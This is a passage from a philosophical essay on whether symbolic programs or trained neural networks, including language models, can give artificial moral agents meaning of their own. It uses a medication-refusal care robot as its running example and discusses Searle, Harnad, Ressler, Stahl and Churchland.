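# Whether neural networks can give artificial moral agents meaning of their own

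## Derived meaning, intrinsic meaning and two ways of building a machine

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to make moral decisions and act on them without a person directing each one. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine's internal states could be about something in their own right, as a nurse's thought about a patient is, or whether they have meaning only because people interpret them. The disagreement is partly about design. A symbolic architecture is a program that applies explicit rules to symbols its programmers have defined. A connectionist architecture, or neural network, consists of many simple units that learn from data by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Some writers hold that neither design produces meaning of its own, while others think that learning gives a network something that written rules cannot supply.

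Suppose a patient in a nursing home refuses a medicine, and a care robot must either report the refusal to a doctor or let it stand. Reporting may prevent harm, but it bypasses the patient, who has made a choice about their own body.

### A robot with written duties

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have built systems for almost exactly this decision. When a competent adult patient had rejected a treatment, their early program MedEthEx advised the health worker whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) scored both options on three duties from biomedical ethics: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

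The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction, and the designers gave each number a meaning. Under the harm duty, −2 means that the action will probably cause severe and avoidable harm, and +1 that it will probably prevent some harm. Autonomy takes only three values here: −1 for pressing the patient again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker thinks is less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation sufficiently and isn't driven by outside pressure or by something like pain or irrational fear. Four cases served as training examples.

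| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again (harm, good, autonomy) | Accept (harm, good, autonomy) | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in denial about the cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
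| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The team did not write the decision rule by hand but derived it using inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical clauses covering every positive example and no negative one. The resulting rule is to challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. The rule also covers the other 14 of the 18 possible cases of this kind of dilemma. The symbolic version therefore learns too, but it counts as symbolic because its learning works on symbols whose meaning people fixed beforehand and produces a rule that anyone can read.

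The Andersons later put a similar principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that brings patients their medicine and emails an overseer when necessary. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, says that the overseer, typically a physician, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest good the dose could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot computes its duty levels from these and recomputes them as time passes. If missing a dose could do harm of level 2 within four hours, and the level rises evenly, the level is 1 after two hours. The entries don't include why a patient refuses, and the article's version of the robot's principle omits the condition about full autonomy.

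Another version has seven duties, including honouring commitments and keeping the robot ready for work. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten inputs, including "refused medication", and six actions, including notifying. In their worked table, notifying scores −2 on respect for autonomy, reminding scores +1 on honouring commitments, and the principle selects reminding. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the approach in a simulated eldercare robot and a real one. They defend relying on ethicists' agreement by arguing that people agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another.

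A state of this robot stands for harm because people have given it that meaning. A physician types in an estimate, the program turns it into a number, and the designers have specified what the number means. If a programmer renamed the variable to "rainfall" throughout the code, the robot would behave in exactly the same way.

### A robot that learns from cases

For the second version, programmers collect past refusals, have ethicists label each one "report" or "leave", and let a network adjust itself until its outputs match the labels. The programmers do not write a rule or run a search for one.

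The basic part of a network is a unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a single unit receives three inputs: the harm a missed dose could do (0 to 2), the good it would forgo (0 to 2), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous (1 for yes, 0 for no). The starting weights are arbitrary, say 0.3, 0.4 and −0.5, with a constant of −1.0. A case comes in with harm 2, good 1 and a refusal that is not fully autonomous:

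sum = (0.3 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0) − 1.0 = 0

A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1, here 0.5. The unit is undecided. The ethicists' label is "report", which counts as 1, so the error is 0.5. Training then changes each weight by a small rate times the error times the input that the weight multiplies. With a rate of 0.2, the weight on harm becomes

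0.3 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 2) = 0.5

The same rule raises the weight on good to 0.5 and the constant to −0.9. The weight on autonomy doesn't change because its input was 0. Given the same case again, the network would compute a sum of 0.6 and an output of about 0.65. Training repeats this step over many cases. In a network with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

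For example, a unit could have weights of 2 for harm, 1 for good and −5 for full autonomy, with a constant of −1.5. If it reports whenever the sum is above zero, it gives the same answer as the MedEthEx rule in all 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues rejected a plain weighting of duties as too inexpressive. They were right about a weighting that has to rank any two actions by their duty scores alone, since no three weights fit even the four training cases. The unit avoids this problem because its constant gives it an initial bias against reporting.

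Two robots could therefore behave identically throughout this range, even if one follows a readable rule and the other uses four numbers. Watching them would not reveal whether either has states that are about harm.

In the one-unit robot, "harm" still means what it meant in the Andersons' systems, because a person supplies the harm score. Learning has changed only how much the score counts. It is harder to say where meaning comes from in a larger network that takes raw input such as the patient's speech, a camera image or the readings on a chart. Such a network has units between input and output to which no programmer has assigned a meaning. Suppose that after training, one of them becomes active when a patient refuses insulin or a heart drug, but stays inactive when the patient refuses a vitamin pill. An engineer who finds it might call it the harm unit. It might stand for harm because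 the engineer says so, because ethicists supplied the labels, or because training tied it to harm itself. Only the third explanation, if it holds up, would give the unit a meaning that does not derive from people.

### Aboutness, borrowed and otherwise

Philosophers call this property intentionality. Despite its name, it has no special connection with intentions, which are just one of many kinds of intentional state. *Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) explains it as aboutness. A belief is about something and a desire is for something, but that thing need not exist, since a person can want to ride a unicorn.

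The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that pictures, signposts and words, like beliefs and perceptions, are about things, but that their aboutness seems to come from the minds that produce them. This kind of meaning is called derived, because a state has it only if designers, users or observers give it that meaning. Intrinsic meaning, also called original intentionality, does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

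The figure 39 on a digital thermometer has derived meaning. It means that the patient's temperature is 39 degrees Celsius because a manufacturer calibrated the device and nurses know the scale. Under another convention, the same figure could be a room number. When a nurse sees the patient's flushed face and comes to believe that he has a fever, her belief has intrinsic meaning. It is about him whether or not anyone else interprets it, and it is true or false depending on whether he has a fever. However, the thermometer's sensor would respond to heat even if nobody were left to read the display, and whether such a link can amount to meaning is one of the points in dispute.

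The philosopher John Searle distinguished derived from intrinsic meaning. He grounded the meaning of language in what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech acts and intentionality* calls "the more biologically basic intrinsic intentionality of the mind/brain". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the contrast into the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself. Not everyone accepts this contrast. Allen reports that, according to Daniel Dennett, not even human intentionality is intrinsic.

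The robot's written harm score clearly has derived meaning, like the thermometer's reading. Whether the unlabelled unit has intrinsic meaning is disputed. Ressler (2003), in *Connectionism and the Intentionality of the Programmer*, is sceptical about both designs because a programmer's intentional states play a part in making either one. On this view, anyone who claims that the machine has intrinsic meaning must first show that the programmer's contribution does not account for it. Ressler offers this as a reason for doubt and does not claim that building a machine with intrinsic meaning is impossible.

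Intrinsic meaning is easily confused with consciousness. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and it at least seems possible to have either meaning or consciousness without the other. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and Searle's own example of a mental state without an object is a depression that is not about anything in particular. Some philosophers think that intentionality nevertheless depends on consciousness, but that claim needs an argument. Ressler sets the matter aside, comparing consciousness to a flag on a tower whose foundations are still in doubt. Intrinsic meaning also differs from intrinsic value, which is the value something has for its own sake. The belief that a bus is late has meaning of its own but may have no value to anyone. The meaning of life, in the sense of a purpose that makes living worthwhile, is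 a different subject again. A robot whose states were about harm would not, for that reason alone, have a purpose in life or a claim to our concern.

### Why a language model counts as a neural network

Someone building the care robot today would probably start from a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots. Developers first train the model to predict text. It receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "The patient refused her" it might give "medicine" a probability of 0.1. If "medicine" comes next in the training text, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of them, to raise that probability. This is the same kind of weight update as the robot's, on a much larger scale. Preference fine-tuning then rewards the model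 for outputs that people, or models standing in for them, judge better. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing a program that passes its tests.

A language model is connectionist in design, although its use of words can make it look like a symbolic system. No programmer has defined "harm" for it or written a rule that uses the word. The model handles the word as a token, an index number linked to a list of numbers learned in training, and most of the computation between input and output consists of weighted sums. Even an instruction such as "respect a patient's refusal" enters as more text to process, whereas a symbolic program would have a line of code to execute. But the training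 text already meant something to the people who wrote it, so a sceptic can reply that the model only borrows its meaning from them.

### The disputed claim

How much this matters depends on what kind of moral machine one wants. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes four grades. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, as a watch does when it helps its owner arrive at an appointment on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. The Andersons' robots aim at the explicit grade within a narrow domain, and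 Moor allows that a trained network might reach it in a different way.

Moor observes that many people draw a sharp line between full ethical agents and the lower grades. Some of them argue that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, and others argue that no machine can become a full ethical agent. Stahl reaches a similar conclusion in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* through an argument about meaning. Stahl defines information as data with meaning and argues that moral action and reflection require information in this sense. Computers "in their current form" process data without capturing what the data mean, so Stahl concludes that they are not moral agents.

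If one takes intentionality from Moor's list and applies the thought to both architectures, the disputed claim comes out as follows.

- Premise 1: Neither a symbolic nor a connectionist architecture creates intrinsic meaning.
- Premise 2: Moral decisions require intrinsic meaning.
- Conclusion: Neither architecture yields a genuine moral agent.

The argument rules out genuine moral agents only if "creates" is read broadly enough for the first premise to exclude meaning that a network acquires from its training, or from a body and surroundings it has to deal with. A bare wiring diagram is not about anything, and few defenders of neural networks would say it was. But they can accept this and still hold that a network acquires meaning from those other sources.

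## The case that neither design creates meaning of its own

The best-known argument for this position is John Searle's, which was originally about written programs. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, and ten years later he extended the argument to neural networks. Later sceptics focus less on programs themselves and more on what people contribute when they build, train and interpret a network.

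### The room and the gym

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, none of which he understands, and a rule book in English. People outside hand in batches of symbols, and he looks up their shapes in the book to find which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are questions and his replies are answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. When someone asks for his favourite colour, he answers that it is blue without knowing that the question is about colour. The rule book is the program and Searle is the computer. If he doesn't learn what the symbols mean by running the program, he argues, no other computer can either.

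He also gives the argument as a short derivation:

- Programs are formal: they operate on symbols by shape, not by meaning.
- Minds have contents, which are about things.
- Operating on symbols by shape neither constitutes meaning nor suffices for it.
- So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

A clerk in such a room could run the Andersons' medicine robot. The clerk would receive a slip with a 2 and a −1 on it, look up in the book which slip to hand out, and never learn that there is a patient.

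The conclusion doesn't extend to all machines. Searle thinks that brains are machines that think, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials. Such a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, which a program alone wouldn't supply. He doesn't say which powers these are, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them.

A popular objection is that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man inside it doesn't. Searle replies that he could memorise the rule book and the symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply is less decisive than he thinks, because a defender can say that the memorised program is a separate system that understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that shuffling symbols gives nobody access to their meanings, which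 repeats the third step of the derivation.

He has another argument that doesn't depend on what the man in the room understands. The man could decide to treat the symbols as chess moves, and a woman at the window could read them as stock-market predictions. The shapes and the rules fit all these readings, so they can't determine that the symbols are Chinese sentences rather than chess moves. Almost every later case against networks uses a version of this argument.

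To extend the case to networks, Searle replaces the room with a gym full of people, each doing the work of one node or connection. One of them receives a slip with a 2 on it, multiplies by 0.5 and passes on a 1. Together they answer Chinese questions correctly, though none of them knows any Chinese. Searle adds that a serial computer, which takes one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel one can. So if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese just by doing the computation, a network doesn't understand it just by doing an equivalent one.

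In *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue of Scientific American, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They deny that the story establishes the third step, which they say already carries 90 percent of the weight of the conclusion. Their parallel case is a man waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark. An opponent of Maxwell could have concluded that electromagnetic forces aren't sufficient for light. The magnet actually moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to make visible light. The Churchlands think the Chinese room could mislead us in the same way.

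The Churchlands also deny that networks are the kind of system Searle had in mind. A network transforms one pattern of activity into another, and following rules for symbols is just one skill it might learn. They reply to Searle's gym example that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. A gym on the scale of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, but if it faithfully copied a brain, the Churchlands would expect it to think.

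Searle rejects the comparison with light. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that researchers could investigate, while a symbol, considered only as a symbol, can only trigger the next step of the program. If the Churchlands appeal instead to the physical machine that runs the program, they are no longer defending the claim that the program is enough.

Searle is right about the mechanics. A network on an ordinary computer is a program for doing arithmetic, even though nobody wrote a rule in it about harm or Chinese, and slips of paper could carry the same numbers. But the fact that the people in the gym don't understand Chinese proves little about whether the gym as a whole does. Searle himself allows that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, and insists only that computation wouldn't explain them. That claim relies on the original Chinese room argument,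 so the gym gives his conclusion no independent support. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, also holds that extending the argument to networks is fallacious.

### Grounding from scratch

The symbol grounding problem is the question of what would resolve the same worry. Taddeo and Floridi recount in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* that Harnad compared a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

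Harnad's own answer depended on neural networks. A network would make internal copies of what the sensors receive, compare them to find what stays constant across examples of a kind, and attach a name to that kind. A separate symbolic part would then combine the names. A care robot built this way would connect the word "pill" to a learned ability to recognize pills as well as to other words.

In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi judged this proposal and seven others by what they call the zero semantical commitment condition, or Z condition, and concluded that all eight failed. Under this condition, the designers may not install anything in the agent that already has meaning, and nobody who already understands meanings may supply them from outside. The agent may have sensors, algorithms and a capacity to learn, provided that none of these comes with meaning built in.

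They illustrate the failure of Harnad's proposal with PERC, an imaginary agent that has a camera and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If PERC's network learns under supervision, the category comes from the person who selected the training examples and corrects the outputs. An unsupervised network receives no correct answers, but they argue that it still needs built-in biases to find the desired patterns and a person to check whether those patterns make sense. Reinforcement learning fails as well. In CLARION, a system that learned by trial and error, the programmer had decided what counted as a task, a success and a reward. Artificial evolution also fails, because a programmer writes the formula that determines which agents survive.

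Taddeo and Floridi still think grounding is possible. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), they propose a robot whose symbols first stand for internal states that its own actions produce, such as the state it enters when it turns left. They think the robot meets the Z condition because no goal or trainer has to select these states.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, answers that nothing can meet the Z condition, including their robot. Meaning requires an agent with some direction or goal, and the condition seems to rule out both goals the agent is born with and goals it receives from outside. Müller points out that this also excludes evolution's contribution to a species. Children are born with biases about what to notice, and adults who already speak the language correct their words, so by the letter of the condition a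 child's word "dog" would not be grounded either. Failing the condition therefore can't be what separates networks from people. The criticism still allows a weaker demand, that anyone who says a network has meaning of its own should be able to explain that meaning without relying on what its trainers meant.

### Bacon, baritones and the programmer

Ressler makes this weaker demand and traces the programmer's contribution through two small networks. He is arguing against Paul Churchland's remark that a network trained to recognise faces had developed "a family of rudimentary concepts".

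In Ressler's supervised example, sensors turn the smell of an air sample into numbers, a hidden layer processes them, and three output nodes stand for bacon, ham and pork chops. The programmer trains the network on labelled samples of each meat until it can also recognise a ham it has never processed. The care robot learned from labelled refusals in much the same way.

The programmer introduces human meaning by deciding that node A will represent bacon, though any other node would have worked as well. Training then builds this decision into the weights, because the programmer has already sorted every sample. The output layout also follows the programmer's concepts, with one node for each, although nobody thinks that the concept of bacon is stored in a single neuron.

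What the network learns also depends on the programmer's choice of categories. If the programmer adds a fourth output, all the weights may have to change, since each one contributes to every output. The network has therefore learned at most to distinguish bacon from the other meats on the list. Ressler makes the same point about a network for reading letters. A person can tell an A from a comma, a triangle or a smiley face, but no list of outputs could cover every possible mark.

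His third complaint is the relabelling problem. If a network for classifying moral acts had exactly the same weights as the bacon detector, that would seem a poor reason to conclude that moral acts and pork products have the same conceptual structure. The care robot's single unit has the same problem. If its three inputs were relabelled as rain, wind and whether there is a roof, the same unit could sensibly be used to decide when to call off a picnic.

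Ressler accepts that training gives a network's outputs some foundation that a written program lacks, and that raw sensor readings are no more suspect as a starting point than signals from a nose or an ear. He also accepts that accidental matches like the one between pork and morality become much less likely as the outputs become more complex. His objections concern how people built and interpreted networks at the time.

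In the self-organizing version, nobody assigns the outputs in advance. The weights start at random, so a given smell happens to activate one output more than the rest. That output suppresses the others, and training strengthens its response to the smell. Eventually one output may respond to bacon, another to ham and another to pork chops, while a fourth remains unused. The programmer finds out which output responds to bacon by holding bacon under the sensor and seeing which one activates.

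In this design, people add the meaning afterwards, by interpreting the network. Ressler imagines replacing the smell sensors with sound sensors without retraining the network. If the bacon node now responded to baritone voices, the programmer would follow the same procedure and say that it represents a baritone. The network processes numbers in either case. The programmer also cannot simply choose which concepts such a network will form. To get a concept about stock prices, the programmer has to supply data that already depend on human practices, or design the network around a human analysis of the subject. Moral concepts such as consent and refusal depend just as much on human practices, so this difficulty is especially relevant to a moral agent.

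The sensor swap isn't enough to prove Ressler's point. One could equally say that the node still represents bacon, because bacon shaped it, and is now misfiring. This reading fits teleosemantic theories, on which a state's content depends on what the state was selected to track. Ressler doesn't argue against these theories. He assumes that the network as it is now would have to settle the content, whatever its history.

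His points also apply unevenly to a language model, for which nobody defines "harm" in advance. People contribute meaning mainly through the text they wrote, the judgements they reward and how they interpret the model's output.

### Stahl and the Moral Turing Test

Stahl bases an argument about moral agency on computers' lack of meaning. He starts by considering only cognitivist ethical theories, on which moral statements can be true or false, because he thinks they give computers the best chance of being moral agents. Utilitarian and Kantian theories are both cognitivist. If morality consists of truths, an information processor might only have to combine the true principles with the facts of the case. A computer could add up utilities faster than a person, or check whether everyone could follow a given rule without contradiction.

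Stahl thinks this fails at the step from data to information. Suppose someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. The person may be trying to murder her, saving her from a reckless skater, or doing what she asked, or may have been startled by a bird. An unlimited number of facts might matter, and no algorithm can settle in advance which ones do. Stahl argues that people can pick out the relevant facts because they are in the situation and share the practices that give it meaning. Computers don't grasp that meaning, so they can't tell which facts are relevant.

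To avoid an endless dispute about what meaning is, Stahl turns to the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. A questioner talks about morality with a person and a machine. If questioners can't identify the machine at better than chance, it counts as a moral agent. Stahl expected computers to fail for the foreseeable future because they take no part in using and developing a language, which is where he locates meaning. He says this is a judgement about the computers of the time, not a proof about all computers. He also grants that a machine able to pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one.

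Current language models challenge this argument. Even Keshet, a sceptic discussed next, grants that they produce sophisticated moral arguments and judgements that fit the context. If picking out the relevant facts requires meaning, as Stahl supposed, then a model's success at it is some evidence that the model has meaning. A defender can reply that the model succeeds without meaning, but must then give up the claim that a lack of meaning would show in the machine's performance. Stahl leaves room for that reply, since he says that passing the test would open another debate about moral status, but the test would then no longer serve his original purpose.

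### Sampling, training and choice

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes an argument about transformer-based systems, which include most large language models. The argument doesn't depend on these systems performing poorly.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments. We blame a liar, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.
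2. Such agency requires intrinsic meaning and the ability to take one's actions as one's own. A person who intends to keep a promise can recognise later whether they kept it.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility. It consists in acting for reasons and owning the action, not in being unpredictable.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic meaning nor the ability to take their actions as their own.
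5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Whether responsibility needs intrinsic meaning is a separate dispute. The claim about transformers in the fourth premise is the one that bears on networks. To support it, Keshet draws on Searle and Harnad and describes how the models work. Keshet writes that "sampling is not used during training", meaning that the model only predicts the next word of human text and doesn't generate anything of its own or correct itself. The training objective captures regularities in language rather than truth.

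This describes the first stage of training well, but it is wrong about models that developers go on to train with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the model itself has sampled. Suppose that a model asked about a refused medicine gives "report" a probability of 0.6 and "leave" a probability of 0.4. It samples "leave", and a grader gives that answer a reward of 1. In the simplest version of the method, with a step size of 1, the update acts on the log-odds of "report":

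before: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

after: 0.405 − (1 × 0.6) = −0.195

The probability of "leave" rises from 0.40 to about 0.55. With a reward of 0, nothing would have changed.

Sampling is part of training, and the model learns from its own attempts. When developers reward results they can check, what the model learns depends on whether its output works, not just on whether people tend to write such things.

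It doesn't follow that reinforcement learning supplies meaning. The calculation above would have been the same if "leave" had appeared in a human text and the model had learned to predict it. The differences are that here the model produced the word and a grade determined how much it counted. Taddeo and Floridi's objection to CLARION still applies, because people chose the tasks and the rewards. Keshet's conclusion may still be right, but this account of training can't support it.

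Keshet is right that sampling a token at random isn't a choice, just as a die doesn't choose the number it lands on and isn't responsible for it. But, as Keshet notes, an operator can remove the randomness by having the model always output the most probable token. Any choice in the system would have to lie in the computation that produces the probabilities, so the randomness of the last step doesn't show whether the system makes choices.

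Keshet considers four objections. The first is Daniel Dennett's proposal that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well. Keshet replies that useful prediction doesn't make beliefs meaningful to the system, which restates the disagreement. The second is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough, but functionalists agree, since they care about the causal organisation in between. The third is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if it has causes. Keshet accepts this but denies that transformers respond to reasons at all. The last objection is that models reason well about morality. Keshet replies that a model may endorse promise-keeping in one conversation and justify breaking promises in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. That could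 be a serious defect, but many people are also inconsistent about promises, and the claim is about behaviour and would have to be tested.

### Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

A thermometer's display has at least derived meaning, but in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that a language model's sentences have even literal meaning, as a person's remark about the weather does. They argue that words mean something on a given occasion only if they are used with certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

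Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she believes the animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, which would mean that her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, settles what "bat" means. They extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall", and finally to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages.

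The intentions needn't be deliberate. Sita has separate concepts of the animal bat and the sports bat, and her intention consists in one of these concepts having led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. Its developers choose tokens for efficiency, so the tokens often don't match units of meaning. The word "bat" has the same numerical encoding in both senses. The same architecture can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the model's numbers marks them as language. Training rewards token prediction throughout, so if the model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens occur together.

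Parts of this case are weaker than they look. A transformer starts with a single list of numbers for the token "bat" but revises it at each layer using the surrounding words, so the result after a sentence about caves differs from the result after a sentence about baseball. The model can therefore have different internal states for the two senses, which is roughly what Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe in Sita. Their account of training, like Keshet's, also leaves out rewards for the model's own attempts. They can still reply that someone could interpret the two states in endless ways, but that repeats Searle's chess argument and doesn't depend on how tokens work.

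Hattiangadi and Schoubye spend more effort on a reply from externalists, who think that facts outside a speaker's head fix what words refer to. A student who knows nothing about Peano except a false sentence from a website can still refer to him, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model might do the same, since its training text also has a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the requirement of intention and hold that a system's term refers to the main causal source of the information it has stored with that term. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a language model stores no information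 about objects, and that a common name such as "Muhammad" has no single main source.

Other philosophers think a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. On this view, a model that uses "and" according to the rules of logic means what we mean by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it connects are already statements.

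On this view, chatbots seem to make sense because readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker produced the text. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like the sentence about the bat, a passer-by would read it in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, and they accept that people can gain knowledge from it. A photocopy of a book, by contrast, preserves what the author meant.

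To show that a language model isn't like a photocopier, the paper imagines a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If English and English* texts had identical statistics, a model would learn the same weights from either. This is the paper's best argument, and it does show that the weights alone don't determine what the words are about. An externalist can accept that and say the two models refer to different things because their training texts came from different communities. The disagreement is then about whether history can fix meaning without an intention, which the thought experiment doesn't settle.

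### What a camera would change

Suppose the care robot has a camera and a microphone, and developers train it with rewards that depend partly on how patients fare. Several steps in the sceptics' argument then no longer apply, at least in their present form. The robot has more than words to learn from, and a robot trained among speakers of English would hear the same sentences as one trained among speakers of English* but see different things happen. Keshet argues that current models with cameras still depend mostly on text and often describe things that aren't there. If so, this is a fault in present systems that better training might reduce, not a consequence of the architecture.

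The other steps apply to many more systems. Searle's claim that formal operations don't suffice for meaning applies to every program, whether a person wrote its rules or training set its weights, and would apply to a perfect simulation of a brain. The Z condition covers any artificial agent whose makers chose its goals. Relabelling applies to any system described purely as numbers and rules, including a brain described that way, which is why Searle attributes the brain's meaning to its causal powers and not to any program it might run. But a working robot also has causal powers, since light from a patient changes its states and those states move its arm. Searle lists the proposal to connect a computer to cameras and limbs among the objections he considers inadequate, but he doesn't answer it separately in his 1990 article. Relabelling can't refute it either, because a new label on the harm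 unit would not change which patients had shaped it.

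## The case that trained networks acquire meaning of their own

Philosophers who think that networks can have intrinsic meaning usually start from how a network's states arise. The cases a network learns from shape its internal states, whereas a programmer who chooses a symbol could have chosen another. These philosophers have to show that this difference in origin affects meaning.

### Labels and patterns

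Bechtel (1989), in *Connectionism and Intentionality*, argued that the basic symbols of a symbolic program are arbitrary. Nothing about the symbol for Sarah ties it to Sarah. Only a user's interpretation determines what it is about, as in Searle's chess example.

Bechtel thought that hidden units, which lie between a network's input and output, were different. His example was a network that Geoffrey Hinton had designed to learn two family trees, one British and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to identify the relative. Twenty-four input units, one per person, fed into six hidden units, too few for each person to have one. During training, the hidden units came to encode a person's family tree, generation and branch of the family, though the input units coded only for individual people. Bechtel concluded that such states are "naturally seen as being about the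 entities supplying the input". He conceded that researchers had still chosen what the input units stood for, and he expected a network connected directly to sensory receptors to avoid this. But the phrase "naturally seen" gives his conclusion little support, since sceptics agree that observers find it natural to interpret networks.

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, used the same contrast to reply to Searle. In a symbolic program, the items that the program manipulates, such as the token ELEPHANT, are also the items that stand for things. In the networks Chalmers calls subsymbolic, the computation works on single units and connections, while a pattern of activity across many units stands for an elephant.

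A program that uses the token ELEPHANT could use APPLE instead. The machine may encode the token in eight bits, but it always handles them as a block, and any other eight would do. A trained network's pattern for elephant is more than a label, because swapping it with the pattern for dog would stop the network from working properly, and changing the weights to compensate would interfere with the network's other representations.

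Chalmers also thinks that Searle's premise about formal operations would wrongly rule out meaning in brains, since neurons follow the laws of physics without regard to meaning. He thinks Searle can claim only that manipulating atomic tokens never gives those same tokens meaning. That may count against symbolic programs, but a network doesn't manipulate its patterns directly. Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, likewise accepted Searle's case against traditional AI and looked to brain-like architectures to avoid it.

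This reply does not cover every neural network, because Chalmers classes a network in which single units stand for concepts as symbolic. That would include the network in the care robot with three labelled inputs. His argument also removes an obstacle to the patterns having meaning without showing that they do have it. Searle's chess example still applies to them, because although exchanging two patterns breaks the network, all of them could be reinterpreted at once as being about some other subject without affecting how it works.

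### Moral concepts as places in a space

Paul Churchland described the patterns geometrically. If a network has two hidden units, each case it processes produces two activation values, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. With 80 hidden units, the point lies in a space of 80 dimensions. Training moves the points until cases that call for the same answer lie close together. Churchland called the centre of such a cluster a prototype and identified the concept with the region around it.

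He applied this to morality in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) and later essays. On his account, children learn moral concepts mainly from examples and correction, much as they learn to recognise faces, rather than by memorising rules. The learned space separates morally significant situations from insignificant ones, then praiseworthy acts from bad ones, with smaller regions for lying, cheating and so on. A person sees an act as a betrayal when it falls in the region for betrayal. People may therefore accept all the same rules but disagree about a hard case because they place it near different prototypes.

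Suppose two care robots have learned three moral prototypes. One robot has two hidden units and the other has three.

| Prototype | Robot with two hidden units | Robot with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Coercion | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Respecting a refusal | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.74, 0.82, 0.2) |

The two-unit robot considers leaving a confused patient without insulin, and the case lands at (0.2, 0.2). Its distance from each prototype is the square root of the summed squared differences:

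neglect: √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14

coercion: √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22

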